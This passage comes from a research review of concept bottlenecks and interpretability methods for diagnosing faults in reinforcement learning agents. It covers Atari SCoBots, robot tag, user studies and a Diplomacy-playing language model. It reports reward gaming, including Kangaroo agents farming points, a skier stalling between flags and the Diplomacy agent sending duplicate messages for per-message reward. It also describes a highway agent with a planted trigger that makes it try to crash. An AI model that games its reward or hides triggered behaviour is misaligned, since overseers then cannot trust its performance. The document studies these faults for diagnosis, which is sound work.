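The concept predictor g turns the state s into a list c of yes-or-no values, and the policy π turns that list into an action a. For the invented chess agent that loses to a back-rank mate, c might have three entries: "the back rank is weak", "a pawn is free to take" and "the enemy has a queen". In the position where the agent goes wrong, the correct list is (1, 1, 0).

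A person can read the list before every move and overwrite any entry, which helps separate the possible causes of the blunder. If the first entry is 0, the agent has misread the position, and setting the entry to 1 shows whether the correct value would have prevented the blunder. If the list is right and the rook still takes the pawn, the fault is in π. There are only eight possible lists, so an investigator can try them all and see whether the move depends on the free pawn or on the enemy queen. If the list has no entry for the back rank, the agent cannot take it into account.

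These tests are cleaner than interventions on an ordinary network. The only input to π is the list, so no hidden copy of a concept can make up for the one the investigator overwrites.

### Objects, relations and rules in Atari games

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots for nine Atari games. A SCoBot chooses an action in three steps:

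1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations from these properties, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the resulting values and ends in an action.

In Skiing, one rule is that the agent steers right if the signed horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is greater than 15 pixels. Decision trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning, so the researchers first train a small neural network for the third step and then copy it into a tree.

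The researchers also "guided" some SCoBots by removing concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, adding rewards. The table compares these SCoBots with deep agents, which learn directly from the image. Atari researchers use two versions of the games, and the newer one is harder because it repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chooses.

| Game | Guided SCoBot, newer version | Deep agent, newer version | Deep agent, older version | Human |
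|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 8,503 |
| Boxing | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 | 4.3 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −4,336 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents on every game. In Boxing, only the unguided SCoBots did, with an average score of 97.1. The deep agents scored much higher in the older versions of Asterix and Kangaroo, which suggests that they were a weak baseline in the newer ones. SCoBots also had the advantage of nearly perfect object positions, taken from the game's memory. The scores show that an agent with a bottleneck can play well, but they don't rule out that the bottleneck lowers performance.

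### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The researchers found the Pong shortcut mentioned earlier by reading a SCoBot's decision tree. In the position they examined, the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Across 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

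To check this reading, the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to about the level of random play, even though the deep agents' saliency maps looked sensible. The result is consistent with the SCoBots' tree. It is weaker evidence by itself about the deep agents, because a screen without an opponent looks unlike anything in training. The test with a frozen but visible paddle is more convincing for those agents.

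To fix this, the opponent was removed from the list of objects and the agent was retrained. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden, and it scored about the same as before in the ordinary game (17.5 compared with 17.2). Its list also lacked colours, speeds and several other concepts, but these other changes are unlikely to explain why it could now play against a hidden opponent.

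Removing only the distance between the paddles might not have been enough, because a policy can compute it from their heights. When the researchers removed all relations, the versions with a neural network in the third step got clearly worse in only one of the nine games, while those with a decision tree got worse in six. Removing a concept from a bottleneck therefore also requires removing whatever the policy could use to reconstruct it.

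The repair also prevents the agent from looking at the opponent's paddle to aim away from it, which a good player might do. The repaired agent wins with steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching.

### Rewards written in terms of concepts

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the way earns more points, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. The flaw is in the game's reward, since the agents are maximising it as defined. Delfosse and colleagues used the objects' positions to define an extra reward for moving towards the joey, and the guided SCoBots then completed the level. The deep agents did not complete it, despite fairly high scores.

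In Skiing, one such repair introduced a new flaw. The first extra reward depended on the skier's horizontal distance from the two flags of the next gate, and the agent learned to stop between them. After the researchers added a reward for speed, the agent raced properly. Its final score was about 83% of the way from a random player's score to a human's.

### Overwriting concepts in a game of tag

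Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams to defend a location in a game of tag. The attackers followed one of three scripts: sweep left, sweep right or move at random. Each defender had to predict five concepts:

- range: whether an opponent is close enough to tag;
- strategy: which script the attackers are following;
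- target: which opponent to pursue;
- the relative orientation of each opponent;
- the relative position of each opponent.

Training combined the usual reward with a penalty for errors in these predictions.

Overwriting the concept predictions changed the defenders' play in the way the concepts' names suggest. When the researchers set "strategy" to "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that side to intercept. Setting "range" to "yes" made them try to tag far more often. Forcing two defenders to pursue the same target lowered their win rate. These results meet the standard for saying that an agent uses a concept.

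The researchers then moved the trained defenders from the simulation to real wheeled robots, which accelerate and turn differently. The win rate fell from 83% to 25%. To find the cause, they supplied correct values for some of the concepts at every step:

| Concepts corrected | Wins in simulation | Wins with real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
| Range, strategy and target | 84% | 20% |
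| Orientation and position | 78% | 80% |
| All except strategy | 81% | 60% |
| All five | 84% | 95% |

The robots were misreading their opponents' positions and orientations. Correcting the other three concepts did not help, but correcting only these two restored most of the wins, so the policy itself still worked. Each test used only 20 real games, so the difference between 60% and 80% could easily be chance, but the rise from 25% to 95% is too large for that. The cameras around the playing area already measured every robot's position and orientation, so a short program could supply these two concepts permanently.

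Overwriting can also reveal flaws in teamwork. *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used it to detect whether agents had learned to coordinate, and found evidence that it can expose "lazy" agents that leave the work to others. If an agent acts the same way no matter how the values for its teammates are overwritten, it is probably not coordinating with them.

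Some recent systems learn the bottleneck's concepts without labels, and people name them afterwards. These names can be wrong, as can the names people give to an autoencoder's features. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) reports that some concepts affected play much more than others when switched on or off one at a time in a StarCraft II battle. Results for such concepts can be hard to interpret. *Prism* reports that the win rate rose when the agent made random moves wherever any one of three learned concepts applied, and suggests that these concepts encode bad habits. But it also reports that the unaltered agent won 100% of its games, so the win rate could not have risen.

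### Copies of trained agents

A new agent with a concept bottleneck may not have the same flaws as the existing agent being diagnosed. Distillation starts from the existing agent instead. Researchers record its actions in many states, compute the concepts for each state, and fit a simpler policy that predicts the actions from the concepts. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) uses this approach.

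A copy can closely match the original without sharing its flaw. If the original blunders in 0.5% of states and the copy chooses the same action in 97%, the 3% where they differ could include every blunder. Pong is especially awkward because an agent that follows the opponent's paddle makes nearly the same moves in ordinary games as one that follows the ball, so recorded moves hardly show which one the original follows. A SCoBot's tree is itself a copy of a small neural network, so the tree alone could not establish what that network relied on, and the missing evidence came from hiding the opponent.

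Small copies may also play much worse than the original networks. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, copied neural networks into decision trees and compared their rewards. In a task of crossing an empty room, the network earned an average reward of 0.963 and its smallest copy earned 0.583.

Marton instead trains the tree directly by reinforcement learning. The tree makes strict yes-or-no decisions when it acts, but training treats those decisions as gradual to compute how to adjust the tree. Because the tree is not a copy of another policy, its rules are exactly the ones the agent follows.

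Marton used such a tree to find a case of goal misgeneralization, which the preprint *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) had already described. The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal square without stepping into lava. In training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved this task consistently, but its tree amounted to two rules: to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had not learned to find the goal or to walk around lava.

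When Marton then moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as expected from the tree. After training on levels with random positions, the agent solved the altered levels, and its new tree contained rules for recognising the goal and walking into it.

This is good evidence for the diagnosis, because the test confirmed a failure predicted from the tree. But the grid was designed to test for this kind of failure, so Marton knew what to look for. The tree was also small enough to read. Marton's trees for five standard control tasks averaged about 50 nodes, whereas VIPER, the copying method that SCoBots use, can produce trees with 1,000.

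### Choosing the concepts

An agent with a bottleneck cannot use a concept that is not on its list. When Zabounidis and colleagues left orientation and position off the list, the win rate in simulation fell from 83% to 23%. Leaving out strategy made little difference.

People usually choose the concepts by hand, train an agent, test it and revise the list. Training also requires the correct values of the concepts. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2025) describes the need to supply these values continuously as a significant limitation. Some games don't suit lists of objects. Delfosse and colleagues note, for example, that Ms. Pac-Man would need further concepts to describe its maze.

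Raman and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses a few concepts from a large set of candidates. It looks for concepts that separate states where the same actions have different values, and measures the difference between two states by

D(s, s′) = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

where the maximum is over all actions a. If two states have a large D but the same concept list, the agent has to treat them alike although they call for different decisions.

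A simple example has four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. At each step, the agent earns 1 point in states 1 and 3 and nothing in states 2 and 4, then moves left, moves right or stays. With the single concept "the number is even", it can stay in odd states and leave even ones. With "the number is divisible by 3", it can recognise state 3 but cannot tell state 1 from states 2 and 4, so it leaves state 1 when it should stay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average return is 9.5 with the first concept and about 9.1 with the second.

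In most tests, agents played better with the algorithm's choices than with those of simpler methods. The algorithm's choices also made corrections more useful. When the researchers corrected a random half of the concepts in deliberately weakened agents, agents using the algorithm's choices earned 87% more reward than those using the next best method in the grid game MiniGrid, but only 0.5% more in Boxing.

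However, the algorithm takes its Q-values from an already trained agent, so it selects whatever distinguishes that agent's decisions. In Pong, it could select the opponent's paddle as readily as the ball. This helps when explaining the existing agent, but it could pass a shortcut on to a new one.

### Detection errors and leaks

The agent also needs accurate values for its concepts. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Raman and colleagues report a reward of 77 out of 100 with three concepts and predictors that were 95% accurate. With 85% accuracy, the reward never exceeded 43. In Pong, even 95% accuracy was not enough for near-optimal play.

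SCoBots seem to tolerate some noise. Delfosse and colleagues made the detector miss objects 5% of the time and shifted positions by a few pixels, and the agents learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. But they ran this test on the versions with neural networks, not on the decision trees that people can read.

Information can also bypass the named concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues built a second kind of defender with only range, strategy and target as named concepts, plus an unnamed channel for anything else the policy might need. They tried to keep the channel from duplicating the named concepts by removing correlations with them. On real robots, these defenders won 10% of their games, and none when the researchers corrected the three named concepts. Orientation and position presumably had to pass through the unnamed channel, where nobody could correct them.

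A leak can occur even without such a channel. Suppose a defender predicts "in range" as a probability, and training leads it to output 0.6 when the attackers come from the left and 0.9 when they come from the right. Both values mean "yes", but the policy can use the difference to tell the sides apart. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the policy would prevent this leak. SCoBots avoid it because they compute their concepts with formulas that training cannot change.

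### Whether named concepts prevent shortcuts

The first Pong SCoBot learned its shortcut using only concepts that people had named, so a bottleneck does not prevent shortcuts by itself. Blüml and colleagues used simplified Atari games to test SCoBots and other agents that work with lists of objects, and their results show how well such agents cope more generally.

Colour changes hardly affected these agents. SCoBots with decision trees lost less than 30% of their performance on nine of the fifteen games, and the object-based agents generally adapted better than a deep agent trained with the same algorithm. But most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance for all of them. Blüml and colleagues conclude that working with objects helps but is not enough.

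These failures are more informative than those of the deep agents, which may fail only because they misrepresent an unfamiliar image, such as the parked cars in Freeway. A SCoBot that gets the cars' positions from the game's memory is unlikely to misrepresent them, so if it fails, the problem is probably in its rules.

Even then, the rule may not be a shortcut. Suppose a SCoBot has learned to wait whenever a car is within 20 pixels. This is sensible in ordinary traffic, but the agent would wait forever in front of a parked car. Another SCoBot might time its crossing by a car in a different lane, because traffic in the two lanes always followed the same rhythm in training. Both would get stuck, but only the second relies on a shortcut. An investigator could tell them apart by checking which car's position the tree uses, then moving that car and watching whether the agent crosses.

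## Whether explanations help people find and fix faults

The researchers who found the Pong shortcut had built the agent themselves and knew how to read its decision tree. An explanation is more valuable if other people can act on it too. Some studies ask people whether they like an explanation, some test whether they play the game better after seeing it, and a few test whether they can find or repair a fault in the agent. People may like an explanation and play better after seeing it even if it leaves out the fault.

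### Liking an explanation and playing better with it

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) tested both whether people liked its explanations and how well they played with them. Its program explains why a person's suggested move would fail. It lists every concept that is absent from the state where the move fails, then samples nearby states where the same move works and removes any concept that is also absent from one of them. In one version of Sokoban, for example, the player has to turn on a switch before pushing the box. "The switch is on" stays on the list because it is true in every state where pushing works.

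Of 20 participants, 19 found concept-based explanations more useful than a plain statement of which action had failed. When the explanation was about why a plan was costly, 16 of 20 preferred concepts to a list of each action's cost. In a separate test, people played the Sokoban game with the switch and saw an explanation whenever they tried an impossible move. The 23 people shown concepts finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 shown saliency maps. The maps also highlighted the switch but didn't show what to do with it.

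This result is unsurprising, since the concept explanation states the missing rule outright. The program detected its concepts in images of the game rather than in an agent's hidden activations, so it was explaining the rules of Sokoban, and there was no faulty agent to diagnose.

Das, Chernova and Kim (*State2Explanation*, 2023) tested whether people learn from explanations of a strong agent's moves. Participants played three scored games, saw the agent's moves with or without explanations, and then played three more. In Connect 4, where players try to line up four tokens, an explanation might say that a move controls the centre or blocks a win. Among 75 participants, those given such explanations improved more than those given none and those shown only the recommended move or its estimated value.

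In Lunar Lander, the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. Among 105 participants, explanations that named only the urgent concepts and merged repeated instructions led to more improvement than full explanations, which gave long lists of concepts, or no explanations.

Participants in the Connect 4 study scored points for the same patterns that the explanations named, so they could raise their scores by copying those patterns without winning more games. The explanations came from a separate model that matched each move to a ready-made sentence, so participants would have seen a good reason for a good move even if the agent had made it for a bad one. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves were likewise trying to play better, not looking for its faults.

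### Guessing an agent's goal

Testing whether people can identify an agent's goal comes closer to testing diagnosis. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. For each question, 100 participants saw a game state with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and chose one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

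| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, because only that agent received negative rewards. Accuracy was close to chance for the other three goals. The saliency maps came from a method by Puri and colleagues that had helped chess players solve puzzles, which is evidently a different task from identifying an agent's goal.

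Participants' ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. When explanations described the agent's next action, higher confidence was associated with lower accuracy. Researchers therefore cannot use a questionnaire in place of testing whether people can diagnose faults.

### Repairing a Super Mario bot

In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) let people both question an agent and repair it. They trained a bot on the first level of a Super Mario Bros. clone, then designed a new level where it failed in three places. It ran into enemies when there were coins above it, hit a low platform when it tried to jump on an enemy, and jumped in circles forever in front of a trapped enemy.

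Thirteen people with no experience of reinforcement learning could pause the game and ask, for example, why the bot had not jumped to the right. The answer included the danger, the bot's immediate goal and the variables behind the decision. To repair the bot, they edited a sentence of the same form, choosing the relevant variables, a better action and a goal. The bot practised for 5 to 30 seconds and then used the new behaviour whenever those variables had the same values.

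Twelve of the thirteen got the bot through the level, and fixing the three bugs took 24.67 minutes on average. For comparison, the researchers trained eight bots with changed rewards, which took between three and seven hours. Two of these bots still had all three bugs, and the other six still ran into enemies below coins.

The study is good evidence that non-experts can repair an agent with such a tool, but it does not show that the explanations helped. Nobody used the editing tool without them, and the bot's failures were obvious because it died or got stuck. The study also did not measure whether the repairs made the bot worse elsewhere, although Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that contradictory repairs can cause unwanted behaviour. Their explanations used a short, hand-built list of variables, such as the distance to the nearest enemy, and an agent that learns from images has no such list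 to edit.

### Searching for planted faults

In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) compared two ways of searching for a fault that is harder to see. They built a highway-driving agent that behaved normally until a trigger, such as being in a particular lane next to another car, switched it to a second policy. In one version, the agent then tried to crash into other cars.

Eight participants could use menus to request video clips, such as clips that start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4. The program translated each request into a logical formula and searched recordings of the agent for matches. Five other participants watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, the summary method described earlier. All thirteen had taken a course in AI or machine learning.

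All eight people with the search tool picked the right trigger from a list of four. In a harder task, participants knew the agent was trying to crash but had to work out the trigger themselves. Five people with the tool thought of the right answer at some point, and four of them confirmed and submitted it. Three of the five who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips gave up the correct answer for a vaguer one, because they couldn't retrieve the clips that would have shown which was right.

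Thirteen people are too few to measure the size of the advantage. The task also suited the tool: *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a later version of the study, explains that the researchers chose debugging because they expected repeated searching to help. Like a set of probes, the menus cover only conditions that an expert has listed. Still, the tool helped people find faults without reading any activations, so it is a suitable comparison for concept-based methods.

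*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reviews other tests of this kind. In a 2021 study by Olson and colleagues, non-experts judged a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. The share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw altered game states that would have changed the agent's action. Rachum and colleagues point out that none of these tests compares several explanation methods on the same set of faults.

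An August 2026 proposal, which contains no results yet, would use language models in place of people to test whether explanations help fix faults. A coding agent would receive a deliberately broken agent and either one explanation method or none, then try to repair it. The score would be the repaired agent's performance, whether or not the coding agent could name the fault. Possible faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes an agent settle for small rewards it can reach soon.

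### Sparse features and summaries of Diplomacy games

Watching games becomes impractical when an agent produces millions of words. In Diplomacy, seven players command rival powers, negotiate in writing and often betray each other. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Qwen3, to play the game (*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). They recorded 6,400 games from two training runs, one in which the agent improved and one in which it did not. They looked for changes in its behaviour in two ways.

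In the first, another language model, Gemma 3, processed the transcripts, and a sparse autoencoder turned Gemma's activations into about 262,000 features. Yan and colleagues selected features that became stronger or weaker over training, and a language model named them and grouped similar ones. These features describe how Gemma represents the agent's text. The method doesn't examine the agent's own activations, so it cannot show which concepts the agent uses.

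In the second method, one language model summarised the games and another proposed hypotheses from the summaries. The sparse features showed that the agent increasingly posed as a Napoleonic emperor, issued ultimatums, switched languages and sometimes wrote garbled text. The summaries pointed to broader changes, such as more hostility towards Germany and riskier openings. They also revealed problems with the environment, including mismatches between the game's phase and its recorded state, and a confusing tool for submitting orders. Some sparse features also tracked tool errors.

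The sparse features also exposed a flaw in the training. The agent received a reward of 0.02 for each message, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Simple text searches confirmed both habits. An engineer might have predicted the duplicate messages from the reward rule, but probably not the diary entries. The obvious fix is to stop rewarding duplicate messages, but Yan and colleagues did not test whether retraining without that reward would remove both habits.

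The researchers could have used another feature to detect the failing run early. It was linked to the command that ends a phase of the game, which the agent in that run never learned to use properly. The feature began to differ between the two runs at step 6, while their rewards diverged only at step 9. But the researchers found the feature after they knew which run had failed, and counting how often each agent used the command might have given the same warning.

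Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated the hypotheses without knowing their source. Language models then judged which of two excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis as a hint.

| Source of hypotheses | Developers: worth exploring | Developers: clear | Reported to help the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 21% |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 45% |
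| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 90% |

The developers liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but these helped the judges least, partly because each 250-token excerpt was too short to show a change in strategy. The 21% figure (three significant hypotheses out of 14) is also doubtful, because the three examples printed for this source all have p-values of 0.65 or more.

The hypotheses helped people less than they helped the judges. The 32 volunteers were more accurate than the baseline with seven of the twelve hypotheses from grouped features and one of the six from summaries. The hypothesis that the agent increasingly claims "spheres of influence" raised accuracy to 100%, while one about foreign languages lowered it to 20%, perhaps because some excerpts contained no foreign words. Each hypothesis had only about eight answers, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The reported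 figures also imply the same baseline of 48% for every hypothesis, although the pairs of excerpts differed and some were presumably harder than others.

Yan and colleagues tested whether acting on the hypotheses improves an agent. They described ten behaviours, with three examples of each, in the instructions for an untrained copy of Qwen3 playing as France. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They report a p-value of 0.006, but their calculation fits 20 games per group, while the text describes ten, which would give a p-value of about 0.05.

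Even if the gain is real, the sparse features may not have caused it. Two of the ten behaviours, hostility to Germany and calculated risks, match hypotheses from the summaries. Thirty examples chosen at random from the trained agent's games might have helped as much, but no control group received them. The experiment improved an untrained agent's play but did not repair any fault in the trained one.

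### Whether behaviour reveals faults more cheaply

Much of the evidence suggests that concept-based explanations are unnecessary for finding faults, because watching games or training an opponent finds them with less effort. A trained opponent exposed KataGo's weakness with rings before anyone knew to look for it inside the network. Video was the best explanation in the Ms. Pacman study, and searchable clips revealed the highway agent's trigger.

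Recent tests on language models had similar results. Rachum and colleagues cite an audit in which most methods for examining a model's internals did no better than questioning the model with the same budget. In another, tools that performed well on their own often failed to help an AI investigator. These tests used language models with planted faults, so the results may not carry over to game-playing agents, but they are a reason to include a group without the tool in every comparison.

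Behavioural methods have limits too. Training an opponent can take a lot of computing power, and it finds only faults that an opponent can exploit. A viewer may have to watch thousands of games to see a rare mistake. Above all, knowing when an agent fails does not always show what to repair. Named concepts did show what to repair in the Pong agent and in the robots playing tag.

In both cases, however, researchers could read and change the concepts directly, so these successes are weaker evidence that probing helps with an ordinary network, where the readings may be wrong. A fair test would give two groups the same faulty agent and the same amount of time to repair it, provide probe readings to only one group, and compare the repaired agents. None of the user studies described here did this.

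### Failures spread over many steps

Faults are easier to trace in chess and Go because a single position contains nearly everything that affects the agent's move. An experimenter can move one pawn, copy activations between the network's runs on the two positions, and see what changes. This is harder with an agent that browses websites, because its behavior also depends on the pages it has visited and the actions it has taken, and one different click can lead to a different page.

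In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied such an agent, based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step, it had to choose from a list of the actions available on a live web page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist. Unlike the user studies, this one examined the agent's activations.

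A linear probe could partly predict these errors before the agent started its answer, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Changing the activations along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. If those rates held for 1,000 typical actions, the number of invented ones would fall from 326 to about 96, including 47 new ones. The agent might not complete that many more tasks, because an action on the list can still be useless for the task.

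The correction is useful, but it does not explain the error. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of as JSON, the probe became much less accurate and the correction lost much of its effect. The direction therefore seems to reflect both the error and the prompt's format. A ready-made sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text also yielded no clearly relevant features.

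Aghzal and colleagues also tried to locate the error in particular parts of the network. Their best combination of changes to attention heads and feed-forward layers corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. This suggests that the computation is spread across many components, although other combinations might have worked better.

To test whether the agent relied on the list of actions, the researchers corrupted the list's representation in steps where the agent had chosen correctly. In about half of those steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from its record of past actions, so corrupting the list did not change its choice. An investigator who tested only that half would wrongly conclude that the agent did not rely on the list.

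Comparing a failed step with a successful one was no easier. The researchers tried to create matched pairs by removing the valid action the agent had chosen. This made the agent invent an action in only 38% of cases, and after a single step the two runs had diverged too far to compare.

When an agent invents a button, the fault is relatively easy to study because the error is visible at the step where it occurs. If an agent loses a game of Diplomacy because of a promise it made several turns earlier, an investigator has to find that promise before choosing which activations to examine.
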